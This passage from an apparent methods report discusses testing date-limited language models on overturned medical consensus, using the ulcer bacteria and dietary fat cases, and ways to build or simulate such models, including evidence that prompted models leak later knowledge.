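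According to the usual story, Palmer's paper led researchers to abandon a promising hypothesis and set research back by thirty years. Philosophers have used the story as an example of how a mistaken result can mislead a whole field when scientists share information too freely. Radomski and colleagues tested it by looking at what researchers were publishing before Palmer. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer. They found 184 papers, and obtained and analysed 162 of them. They searched the text of these for words containing "bacter", "spiroch" or "acid", and read every mention of bacteria in context.

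Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those treated this as a serious possibility. The string "spiroch" appeared in none of the 162, while "acid" appeared in 145. A broader search of PubMed records on peptic ulcer gave ten hits for bacteria in those eleven years, most irrelevant, and 234 for vagotomy. In the eleven years from 1954 there were 13 hits for bacteria, though the number should have fallen if Palmer's paper had ended an active line of research.

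The analysis covers only English-language papers in one index, and software assigned the subject labels for 80 of the search results, so it may have missed some papers. It also cannot show when or why researchers lost interest. Still, the analysis makes it hard to believe that one paper ended the hypothesis, because hardly anyone was working on it when that paper appeared. Šešelja and Straßer had argued earlier that the hypothesis still deserved pursuit in the 1950s and that researchers had the means to answer the main objections. They may well be right, but a hypothesis can deserve a better study even if it is not likely to be true.

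The case file should therefore not make Palmer's paper the centrepiece of the 1975 evidence. A tester could run the 1975 case with and without it. If removing the three-page paper turned a confident defence of the consensus into a confident rejection, the model would be giving it far more weight than the field seems to have done. The word counts also give some idea of what a vintage model would learn from pretraining. If only about one paper in forty mentions bacteria as a cause, and usually in a list, the model will learn the majority view almost regardless of how good the arguments were.

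Some relevant evidence never reached the main literature. From 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in the Greek town of Missolonghi, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics and claimed great success. He did not run a controlled trial, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, and Greek medical authorities fined him. His results are unlikely to be in the training text of a 1975 model, so they belong in a separate version of the file, as with the lorcainide trial in the previous section. They should not change a careful judge's view much, because ulcers often heal temporarily without treatment and doctors have been enthusiastic about many treatments that now look useless.

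### The Perth studies and the trials

Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, first noticed curved bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, on a stomach biopsy in June 1979. In *The discovery and pathology of H pylori* (1999), he recalls that colleagues accepted that the bacteria were there only after a silver stain and an electron microscope had shown them clearly, and even then doubted that the bacteria mattered. Barry Marshall, a trainee in gastroenterology, joined him in 1981, and they studied 100 patients who had come for an endoscopy of the stomach. The bacteria did not grow in culture until the laboratory left some plates in the incubator over the long Easter weekend.

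The two men announced the discovery in separate letters to the *Lancet* on 4 June 1983, and their full paper followed on 16 June 1984. Of the 100 patients, 58 had the bacteria. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. The paper gives the rate for stomach ulcers as 77%, but 18 of 22 is 82%. The count of 18 is probably correct, because four patients had both kinds of ulcer, and 18 plus 13 minus 4 gives the paper's total of 27 infected ulcer patients out of 31.

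The link with gastritis, inflammation of the stomach lining, was even closer. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation and in 2 of 31 with none. Marshall and Warren also had an answer to the old objection that nothing could live in stomach acid. The bacteria lay under the mucus that coats the lining, where conditions are close to neutral. Earlier researchers had often cultured only stomach juice, and those who cultured tissue had not used the low-oxygen conditions this species needs.

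None of this proved that the bacteria caused ulcers. The bacteria were also present in 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer, and they may have just grown well in stomachs that were already inflamed. Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, though they believed the bacteria caused gastritis and probably ulcers too. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis. He did not develop an ulcer, contrary to the title of Weintraub's (2010) magazine article, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

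Relapse was a better test. Cimetidine healed ulcers, but they tended to come back when patients stopped taking it. If bacteria caused the ulcers, getting rid of the bacteria should keep them from returning. Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a double-blind trial of this in 1988. They gave 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers either cimetidine or bismuth, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Among patients whose ulcers healed, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did.

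That result was impressive, but it compared patients whose infection cleared with those whose infection persisted, rather than the groups the trial had randomly assigned, so the patients might have differed in other ways. Bismuth might also have protected the stomach in some way other than killing the bacteria. A trial in Vienna, published in 1993, avoided both problems. All its patients took the acid blocker ranitidine, with either two antibiotics or placebos. Ulcers came back within a year in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group.

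In February 1994 the NIH panel recommended antibiotics for every infected patient with an ulcer, but it was more cautious about the cause. It regarded the fall in relapses as the strongest evidence, but found a causal link harder to establish for ulcers than for gastritis, since most infected people never develop an ulcer and no animal model existed. The outcome in the case file should follow the panel's wording. By 1994 experts no longer believed that relapse depended mostly on the patient's constitution, but they had not concluded that infection alone was enough to cause an ulcer.

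### How stubborn the doctors were

The popular story, which Weintraub's article also tells, is partly true. In it, two outsiders had the answer by 1984 and a complacent profession ignored them for a decade. Warren says the *Lancet* held up the 1984 paper for months because its editor could not find reviewers who believed it. The journal published it unaltered after Martin Skirrow, a British authority on related bacteria, had his laboratory repeat the work on a small scale. *Delayed gratification*, an article on the slow acceptance of the theory, describes how microbiologists at a 1983 workshop in Brussels went looking for the bacteria while many gastroenterologists scoffed.

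The dates support a kinder view of the profession, which did not ignore the association. Researchers in several countries confirmed it within a year or two, but they lacked evidence that removing the bacteria helped, and early drug combinations often failed to remove them. Official advice changed less than six years after the 1988 trial and about a year after the Vienna trial. That looks fairly quick compared with LITFL's estimate that a reversal takes about ten years to reach clinical practice, though the NIH recommendation was only the start of that process. The public was slower. PLOS Blogs reports that 90% of Americans still blamed stress and worry for ulcers in 1995.

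Doctors who doubted that ulcers were infectious seem to have been more reasonable than the popular version of the story suggests. Those who insisted that no bacteria could live in the stomach had much less excuse by 1984. The distinction affects scoring, because a researcher who believes the popular version will expect a good judge to have been sure by 1985 that ulcers were infectious. If the doubts were reasonable, a good judge in 1985 would have been about as uncertain as Marshall's more reasonable critics.

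### Five cutoffs on one case

The tester can put the same question to five vintage models, each with its cutoff at the end of a different year. Using several cutoffs shows whether the models' doubt grows when the evidence does, whereas a single answer may be right by chance. To make the answers comparable, the tester should use models that are as similar as possible in size and training, and must keep the wording of the two claims the same.

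The table below suggests answers for the second claim, that people get ulcers because of their constitution, habits and emotional strain. The probabilities are judgments, and they are probably somewhat too high for the early years because anyone who sets them knows the outcome. They start from the 9% of strong cardiology recommendations that fell or weakened at a single revision. A claim about the cause of a poorly understood disease, followed over several decades, deserves more doubt than that.

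| Cutoff (end of year) | Newest evidence of importance | Reasonable chance that the claim is wrong | Flag that the evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Freedberg and Barron; wartime ulcers | 20–35% | Poorly supported |
| 1975 | Palmer; studies of heredity | 15–30% | None |
| 1982 | Relapse after cimetidine and bismuth | 25–40% | Poorly supported, on relapse |
| 1985 | Marshall and Warren | 40–65% | Either answer is defensible |
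| 1990 | First eradication trials | 80–95% | Probably wrong |

A model with a 1950 cutoff could have read about the ulcer personality, the wartime figures, vagotomy, Rosenow's failure, and the 1940 paper and its discussion. It could also have read the gastroscopist Rudolf Schindler. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* quotes his 1947 verdict that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause of chronic gastritis in a single case. In a good answer, the model would say that acid clearly matters but that the evidence on who gets ulcers is mostly clinical impression, which would count as flagging poor support. It would not have to mention bacteria, though it would deserve some credit for noticing that nobody had followed up Gorham's suggestion.

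By **1975**, studies had shown that ulcers ran in families and were more common in people with blood group O, so the part of the claim about constitution had better support than in 1950. Palmer's negative result had also been published. The evidence on the other side was scattered. In the late 1950s, Charles Lieber had found that an antibiotic stopped the stomach from turning urea into ammonia, which suggested that bacteria were living there. In 1975, Steer and Colin-Jones reported bacteria in 80% of patients with stomach ulcers, but identified them as *Pseudomonas*, a possible contaminant. A model whose training text stopped at the start of that year instead of the end would have missed this report, so the file should give cutoffs to the day.

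The right answer here is modest doubt, and a model that raises no flag has not made a mistake. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance that the claim is wrong and ends at 90%. Its odds have gone from 1:4 to 9:1, which is justified only if the evidence is 36 times as likely if the claim is wrong as if it is right. No evidence published by 1975 is nearly that strong. A model that confidently rejects the claim was therefore lucky, tends to reject claims in general, or was exposed to later text. The reasons it gives may help the tester decide which. If it describes curved bacteria living under the mucus, or uses the name *Helicobacter*, which dates from 1989, the tester should suspect leakage. A simple count of flags would give a confident rejection full marks, so the file must state beforehand that a confident flag at 1975 scores zero.

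By 1982, cimetidine had been on sale for about six years, and doctors knew that ulcers came back after treatment. A comparison published in January 1981 had found fewer relapses after bismuth than after cimetidine, and other studies had found that gastritis persisted after the ulcer healed. A good judge could have concluded from this evidence that acid explained healing much better than it explained relapse. The judge would then flag the acid explanation as poorly supported and give relapse as the reason. Marshall and Warren had already done most of their study, but nothing about it appeared in print until June 1983, so any mention of it would be leakage.

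With a 1985 cutoff, the model could now read the two letters, the full paper, the first confirmations from other countries and Marshall's account of infecting himself, but no convincing trial of eradication. It should find the association strong and the direction of cause uncertain. Probabilities of 45% and 55% would both be sensible, so the tester should record the probability itself at this cutoff. A rule that treats only the second as a flag would turn a trivial difference into a hit or a miss. It would also be a good sign if the model proposed a trial to test whether clearing the bacteria prevented relapse.

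By 1990, the 1988 trial and similar results from other groups had been published. The Vienna trial was still to come, so some doubt about cause was reasonable, but a model that still attributed relapse to constitution and stress would have been behind the evidence. If the model flagged the consensus as doubtful at this date, it would do so more than three years before the NIH conference but after the refutation, so the flag wouldn't show foresight. The same is partly true of 1985, so the tester should leave the answers at both dates out of the count of reversals caught in advance and report them separately, as a measure of how well the model's answers reflect new evidence.

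## Preparing a disputed case: dietary fat guidance

Nobody now disputes how the ulcer case ended, but specialists still disagree about whether the advice to eat less fat was wrong, so that advice is harder to use as a test case. Health authorities still give part of it but have dropped other parts, and some governments have banned an ingredient of the margarines that people ate instead of butter. A researcher who is short of famous reversals may be tempted to include the case anyway, because popular books often count it among the great mistakes of expert opinion.

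### The advice and who supported it

In 1977 a US Senate committee published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which proposed that Americans cut total fat from about 40% of their energy intake to 30%, saturated fat to 10%, and cholesterol in food to 300 milligrams a day. Saturated fat is the kind that makes butter and lard solid at room temperature. The proposal was based on the diet-heart hypothesis, which holds that saturated fat raises cholesterol in the blood, which then builds up in the arteries of the heart. The first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, in 1980, repeated the advice on fat and cholesterol without the numbers. In Britain, a 1983 discussion paper from the National Advisory Committee on Nutrition Education proposed the same limits of 30% for total fat and 10% for saturated fat. A year later the government's medical advisers chose looser limits of 35% and 15%.

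The selection rules require a consensus, and one probably did not exist in 1977. *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines* (Harcombe, Baker and colleagues, 2015) quotes an exchange from that July. Robert Olson of St Louis University pleaded for more research before any announcement to the public. Senator George McGovern, who chaired the committee, replied that senators could not wait "until every last shred of evidence is in". The American Medical Association also opposed the committee's dietary goals, and in 1980 a board of the National Academy of Sciences saw no need for healthy adults to eat less cholesterol.

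Support grew over the next few years. The American Heart Association (1978) wanted government food programmes to promote a "fat-modified diet" for everyone who wanted one. *Diet and coronary heart disease* (1982), a review of more than 25 years of research, treated dietary fat and blood cholesterol as causes of heart disease. In December 1984 an NIH panel recommended the 30% and 10% limits for nearly all Americans. The end of 1984 is therefore a better cutoff than 1977 for testing whether a model would have dissented from the experts. A model with a 1977 cutoff can still answer the question, but experts still disagreed about it then.

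### The trials that the committees could have read

Harcombe and colleagues looked for randomised trials from before 1983 that changed people's fat intake for at least a year and recorded deaths. They found six, with 2,467 men and no women. Five of the six enrolled only men who already had heart disease. Blood cholesterol fell by about 13% in the diet groups and 6.5% in the control groups, but 370 men died in the diet groups and 370 in the control groups. These totals match exactly partly because one small control group was counted twice, as its trial compared two different oils with it. Coronary heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups and 216 in the control groups. Only one trial tested a diet with 10% saturated fat, and none tested the full advice. Harcombe and colleagues concluded that governments should not have introduced the advice.

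The review covers the American and British advice together, but one of its six trials, the Sydney Diet Heart Study, appeared in 1978, too late for the Senate committee to have read it. Without Sydney, the review's figures show 172 coronary deaths among 1,006 men on the diets and 191 among 1,003 controls. That difference slightly favours the diets, though it could easily be due to chance. A tester who copied the pooled result into a 1977 case file would give the model evidence that had not yet been published.

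The trials were also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Even with Sydney included, the pooled estimate for coronary deaths was compatible with anything from a 22% reduction to a 25% increase. This evidence supports the claim that trials had not shown the advice to work, but not the stronger claim that they had shown it does not work.

There was also evidence besides the trials. The physiologist Ancel Keys had found in his Seven Countries Study that heart disease was more common where people ate more saturated fat. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a critical history of the advice, notes that the study covered 12,763 men but recorded the diets of fewer than 5% of them. The Senate committee cited a Finnish experiment, described in *Effect of cholesterol-lowering diet on mortality from coronary heart disease* (1979), in which two mental hospitals replaced almost all dairy fat with vegetable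 oils. The researchers reported fewer heart deaths. Harcombe and colleagues excluded the experiment because the patients were not randomised, and because each hospital switched diets halfway through, so deaths in the second half might have reflected the earlier diet.

In FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'*, a critic objected that the relevant question was whether all the evidence up to 2015 supported the guidelines. Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2016) answered that question too, in *Evidence from randomised controlled trials does not support current dietary fat guidelines*, and reached the same conclusion on newer trials. A tester needs the evidence at the cutoff to decide what a good judge should have said, and the evidence now to decide whether the claim was true.

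A vintage model would not learn about all these trials equally. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* found that reviews cited selectively from four early trials of fat-controlled diets in heart patients. Only one of the four, the Oslo trial, concluded in favour of the diet. The researchers in another trial decided that they could not recommend corn oil. If the model were trained on more reviews than original trial reports, it would probably learn the reviewers' choice of evidence along with the evidence.

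### The Sydney and Minnesota trials

The Sydney study ran from 1966 to 1973 and enrolled 458 men aged 30 to 59 who had recently had a heart attack or similar episode. The researchers gave 221 of them safflower oil and a margarine made from it to replace animal fats and ordinary margarine. Safflower oil is rich in linoleic acid, a polyunsaturated fat. The other 237 men received no specific dietary advice. The 1978 report gave total deaths, which were higher in the diet group. It did not break down heart deaths by group, according to *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2013).

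Ramsden's team recovered the data from an old magnetic tape. Over a median of 39 months, 17.6% of the diet group died, against 11.8% of the controls. Coronary heart disease killed 16.3% of the diet group and 10.1% of the controls, even though cholesterol fell by 13.3% in the diet group and only 5.5% in the controls. Each difference in mortality amounts to about a dozen deaths, in men who were already ill and ate far more linoleic acid than most people do.

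The Minnesota Coronary Experiment was much larger and better controlled. From 1968 to 1973, Ivan Frantz and Ancel Keys ran it in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home, where the kitchens could supply every meal. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew who was on which diet. The experimental diet used corn oil and corn oil margarine to cut saturated fat from 18.5% to 9.2% of energy and almost quadruple linoleic acid.

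Frantz, Dawson and colleagues (1989), in *Test of Effect of Lipid Lowering by Diet on Cardiovascular Risk*, published the main results 16 years after the trial ended. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a paper critical of the official advice, reports 27.2 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 person-years on the corn oil diet and 25.7 on the control diet. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered some of the raw data and a 1981 master's thesis by Steven Broste that analysed deaths among 9,423 patients. Cholesterol fell by 13.8% on the corn oil diet and 1.0% on the control diet, but the corn oil diet did not reduce deaths.

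The most quoted result does not show that corn oil killed anyone. Among 2,355 patients who stayed for at least a year, each 30 mg/dL fall in cholesterol was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. But the association was about as strong in the control group, whose diet had hardly changed, and illness can lower cholesterol. Adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure made little difference, but those are rough measures of illness. The autopsy results are also uncertain. Damage from past heart attacks was more common in the corn oil group (41% against 22%), but the team found only 149 of 295 autopsy files.

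The trial's main weakness is that most patients took part only briefly. Average follow-up was about 460 days, and only about a quarter of patients stayed on the diets for a year or more, so most may not have followed them long enough for the change to affect their arteries. The Nutrition Source's *Research Review*, a commentary from Harvard's school of public health, also argued that the trial had serious limitations.

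Another common objection concerns trans fats, which form when manufacturers harden vegetable oil and are worse for the heart than saturated fat. According to *Beneficial Outcomes of Omega-6 and Omega-3 Polyunsaturated Fatty Acids on Human Health*, a 2021 review, trans fats in the margarines probably distorted trials of linoleic acid. This objection seems weak for the Minnesota trial, because the control diet relied on government-surplus margarine and shortening and so probably contained more trans fat than the experimental diet. It is harder to dismiss for the Sydney trial, because nobody recorded what was in the special margarine.

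The disagreement is large. *Dietary fats*, an editorial on the 2016 paper, notes that the Global Burden of Disease project had recently blamed more than 700,000 deaths a year on eating too little omega-6 fat, the group that includes linoleic acid. It says the Minnesota data added to doubts about such benefits. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutrition researcher, replied that going back to the old diet would almost certainly do great harm.

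### What a date-limited model could not have read

A model with a perfect 1977 cutoff could not have been trained on a full report of the Minnesota results, because nobody had published one. At most, its training data could have included a summary from a 1975 conference, no longer than a page, of the effects on heart disease and deaths. If the model supported the fat advice, its answer might be wrong without showing poor judgment. A larger model, or one with cleaner training data, would have the same gap.

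Unpublished results can bias the test toward the experts' view. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the Minnesota researchers may have wanted to determine, before publishing, whether the theory or the trial had failed, and that journals might have rejected a result so contrary to accepted opinion. If results that contradict the experts are less likely to be published, even a model that weighs the published record perfectly will agree with the experts too often.

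If the tester adds the missing results in a second version of the case, as with the unpublished heart drug trial, that version should also describe the results' weaknesses. A careful judge should change its assessment only modestly in response. Ramsden and colleagues pooled the Minnesota trial with four similar ones and estimated a 13% higher risk of coronary death, with a range from 17% lower to 54% higher. This estimate is a reason to doubt the diet's benefit, but it is hardly enough to call the diet dangerous.

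A model with a 1984 cutoff could have drawn a useful conclusion without the results. The 1975 conference summaries showed that a very large trial had taken place. If it had clearly supported the advice, someone would probably have published it in full within a decade. A model that pointed this out would deserve credit for reasoning about what was missing from the literature.

Broste's thesis dates from 1981, so software that sorts documents by date would put it in the training text of a 1984 model. But according to Ramsden and colleagues, nobody had cited it before they did, and it is easy to find now only because of their work. The case file should therefore record when a document became reasonably available as well as when it was written.

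### Four claims and where they stand

"Eat less fat" contained several pieces of advice with different outcomes, so the case file needs at least four claims.

The claim that **cutting total fat to 30% of energy prevents heart disease** has held up poorly. The Women's Health Initiative, a US trial that reported in 2006, assigned 48,835 postmenopausal women to a low-fat diet or their usual one. After about eight years, the rate of coronary heart disease was almost the same in both groups, although the women on the diet had cut fat by only about eight percentage points. The US guidelines had replaced the 30% limit with a range of 20% to 35% in 2005. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans*, a paper that favours low-carbohydrate diets, quotes the 2000 guidelines committee's concern that low-fat advice might lead people to eat too much carbohydrate. The World Health Organization still recommends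 the 30% limit, but to prevent weight gain.

National statistics can't settle this claim. *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* reports that fat fell from about 37% to 32% of American men's energy intake between the late 1970s and 2000. Because people also ate more overall, the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly.

**Keeping cholesterol in food below 300 milligrams a day prevents heart disease.** The US guidelines dropped this limit in the 2015–2020 edition, but still told people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet. Most specialists now think dietary cholesterol matters less than saturated fat. No large trial has tested the limit on its own, so the claim is best treated as unresolved.

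People still dispute the claim that **cutting saturated fat to 10% of energy, mainly by switching to vegetable oils, prevents heart disease**. The 2020 edition of Cochrane's independent evidence review covered 15 trials with more than 50,000 participants. Eating less saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about 17%, but had little or no effect on deaths. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* adds evidence from studies that followed people without assigning them a diet. In these studies, replacing 5% of energy from saturated fat with linoleic acid was associated with 9% fewer coronary events and 13% fewer coronary deaths.

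The verdict depends heavily on which trials are included. Hamley (2017), in *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat*, separated trials in which the groups differed mainly in their fat from those in which other things had changed too, and found no benefit in the better controlled trials. The verdict may also change again. Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2023), who include the lead author of the Cochrane review, announced plans in *Saturated fat and human health* for a new review.

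**Ordinary margarine is better for the heart than butter.** This is the clearest reversal of the four. In 1990 a Dutch experiment showed that trans fats raise harmful cholesterol and lower the protective kind, and in 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to remove their main source from the food supply. A good judge could have been suspicious much earlier, because Ramsden and colleagues report that Frantz and Keys knew before 1968 that trans fats raise cholesterol. Before using this claim, the tester would have to find two documents that recommend ordinary margarine, because much expert advice was about soft margarines, which contained less trans fat.

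### How the label changes the score

Suppose a model with a 1984 cutoff flags each claim as unsupported by the evidence. The table shows how each flag would score if the tester took the outcome from the US guidelines and food rules, from trials that measured heart disease, or from Harcombe and colleagues.

| Claim | US guidelines and food rules | Trials of heart disease | Harcombe and colleagues |
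|---|---|---|---|
| Total fat to 30% | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Dietary cholesterol below 300 mg | Hit, since the limit has gone | No verdict | No verdict |
| Saturated fat to 10% | False alarm | False alarm on events, no verdict on deaths | Hit |
| Ordinary margarine over butter | Hit | No verdict | No verdict |

A model that defended all four claims would get a miss wherever the table has a hit.

Politics can influence official advice, even though it looks like the most objective source of labels. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the guidelines for 2025–2030 as the end of a war on saturated fat. They recommend full-fat dairy and list butter and beef tallow as cooking options, but they keep the 10% limit on saturated fat, as do Britain and the World Health Organization. A tester who relied on news reports could easily have recorded a reversal that isn't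 in the guidelines.

A single disputed label can noticeably change the result, even when the model's answers stay the same. The earlier model caught six of ten reversals and raised one false alarm in ten controls. If it also flags the saturated fat advice and that advice is labeled a reversal, the model has caught seven of eleven reversals, still with one false alarm in ten controls. If the advice is labeled a control, the model has caught six of ten reversals, with two false alarms in eleven controls. Where one consensus in ten is unsound, about 41% of the model's flags would be right under the first label and 27% under the second.

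The saturated fat and cholesterol claims are unresolved, so they should stay out of the main score. The total fat claim is clear enough to include if it is limited to heart disease. The margarine claim could also qualify if the documents exist. The main score should contain only one of these two claims, because they come from the same episode and a model that rated all nutrition advice as doubtful would get both right.

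The tester can put the disputed claims in a separate set and report the score under each plausible label. Someone has to write those labels down before the model answers, because otherwise it is too easy to prefer the authority who agrees with the model. Part of the answer can be scored without settling the dispute about saturated fat. By the end of 1984 there was good evidence that replacing animal fat with vegetable oil lowers blood cholesterol, much weaker evidence that it prevents deaths, and almost no evidence from randomised trials that it prevents deaths in women. A model that gave all three claims the same confidence would have judged the evidence badly.

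## Getting a model that knows nothing after the date

The ulcer case needs models with cutoffs such as 1975 and 1982, and the fat case needs one with a cutoff at the end of 1984. The surest way to get such a model is to build it. Cheaper methods either let in more knowledge from after the cutoff or limit the test to recent reversals.

### Training from scratch

If a developer trains a model only on old text, later knowledge can get in only through misdated documents, later additions to old ones, or tuning. Training such a model need not cost much. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters, on books published between 1880 and 1914. It processed 26.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, in training. This took eight processors 90 hours, which would have cost $1,440 commercially. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve separately trained models with 1.3 billion parameters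 each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each round of pretraining took about 2,000 processor hours, or roughly $4,000 at the same hourly rate.

These models are tiny by current standards. Evans estimates that a state-of-the-art model costs $200 million or more and needs perhaps 50 trillion words of training text, far more than anyone has collected from before 1931. He thinks the shortage is less serious than it looks, because much of the missing text is social media and casual web pages, while most of the best scientific and statistical material from 1990, or even 1900, survives. Another model could also paraphrase the old documents to produce more training text. To keep modern knowledge out, he suggests training a weak model on clean old text and having it write the paraphrases for a stronger one. The paraphrases would probably make the stronger model more fluent, but they would not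 give it any new evidence about ulcers.

### Training in date order

The ulcer case needs models with five different cutoffs, and one training run can produce all five. The developer trains a model on text in date order and saves a copy at each cutoff. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, PIT-4B, this way on a trillion tokens of web text, saving a copy at the end of every year from 2013 to 2024. Evans suggests a variation in which the developer gives the copy saved at a cutoff more training on text from before that cutoff, while the original model continues on to later years.

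Evans expects models made this way to be slightly worse than separately trained ones, because the text changes character as training goes on. A model can also lose older material while it learns newer material. In the consensus test, if doubt about a consensus grows from one copy to the next, the reason may be a better model rather than better evidence, because the earliest copy has had the least training. Kelly and colleagues' main benchmark scores come from the December 2024 copy, and the 2013 copy is probably weaker.

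### Using an existing model on later reversals

Any model can be tested on a consensus that was overturned after its own cutoff. This costs almost nothing, and it is the only method that could test the ministry's actual system. But few reversals are recent enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most capable models have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions. The ministry could record its system's flags today and check them later, but it might have to wait a decade for enough of them to be settled.

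Older models that are still available to download give a longer period after the cutoff from which to draw test cases. The tester should leave a margin after the reported cutoff, because *A Language Model from 1913* notes that the reported and effective cutoffs often differ.

### Adding dates or removing them

Evans also describes a model trained on dated documents from all periods, which a user could ask for an answer as of 1980. He says that this would not be a true vintage model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish vintage models, mentions earlier work that made dates explicit so that users could look up facts that change over time. This approach seems well suited to asking who was president in a given year. It is less suited to judging a theory, because the same weights encode what people wrote before and after the theory was rejected, and the model may not keep the two apart.

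A developer can also take a modern model and tune it on old text. Underwood and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 passages from 1905–1914 for $29.50. Expert readers found 80% of its answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for the larger GPT-4o without tuning. In a harder test, readers had to pick out a real passage from the period shown alongside three model answers. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the tuned model's answer 30% of the time. One question was about beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to a lack of vitamin B1. Tuning can teach a model to write about beriberi like an encyclopedia of 1910 without removing the vitamin explanation it learned earlier.

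The tester can also disguise the case instead of changing the model, removing names and dates so that a modern model does not recognise it. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that in finance this reduces leakage but can damage the meaning of the text. The same would happen with ulcers. If the case file calls the disease "condition A" but mentions that it returns when patients stop taking an acid-blocking drug, a modern model will probably recognise it. If the tester removes that detail too, the model loses the best reason there was in 1982 to doubt the consensus. A disguised case can therefore test little beyond whether a model notices a weak study design.

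### Asking a modern model to pretend

The easiest method is to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed, and about 70% of the time for words that had acquired new meanings. It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer but the question did not mention that event. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but the models tended to give 2021, when the Games took place after the pandemic delayed them.

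Most questions about a past consensus are of this last kind. The question about ulcers does not mention bacteria, but a model trained on text about the bacterium will rate the stress theory as less convincing.

Better instructions help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On the hard questions, where a later event mattered but went unmentioned, GPT-4o's rate of correct answers rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. These rates are higher than those in the earlier paper partly because Asai's team selected the questions differently. The team also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 named events, such as battles, had ever occurred, with a pretended cutoff no later than the year of the event. The right answer was always no. Llama answered correctly 72% of the time with the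 plain instruction and 89.5% with the best version, so about one answer in ten still gave away a later event.

It is unclear whether reasoning at length helps. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, models built to reason before answering did much better on the hard questions. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success rate on those questions fell by half, to 25.1%.

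Li and colleagues tested whether models can pretend not to know later events, using forecasting questions, which are closer to the consensus test. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The models still did better on questions settled before their training ended than on those settled after, whereas they would have done equally well on both if the instruction had worked. The instruction removed 48% of the advantage.

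The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, but GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's average error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, on a scale where always answering 50% gives 0.25. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is only one pair of models, but the difference is hard to explain without leaked knowledge.

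The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. The models built for reasoning had a larger unexplained advantage than the others, yet 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. So when a model argues carefully from 1980 evidence, a tester can't assume that the argument produced the answer.

Some evidence suggests that leaked knowledge matters less for obscure subjects. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that a date-limited model predicted next-day stock returns from news about as well as leading unrestricted models, and concluded that lookahead bias was modest in that task. In Li and colleagues' data, the instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which get much more coverage. Pretending might therefore do less damage with a little-known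 reversal from a catalogue than with ulcers, but the tester would need a vintage model for comparison to know how much less.

### The vintage models that exist

The table lists the main English-language models trained on dated text. The last column gives the share of correct answers on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gives about 25%. The scores come from different teams, so they are only roughly comparable. Scores for the yearly series are for the 2024 versions.

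| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Not given | 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 35.6% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913–1946 | Not given |
| StoriesLM | 0.1 billion | Newspapers | Series, 1900–1963 | Not given |
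| GPT-1964 | 3.3 billion | Books and newspapers | 1964 | Not given |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Not given | Yearly, 1999–2024 | 29.5% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Not given | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 34.7% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 35.1% |

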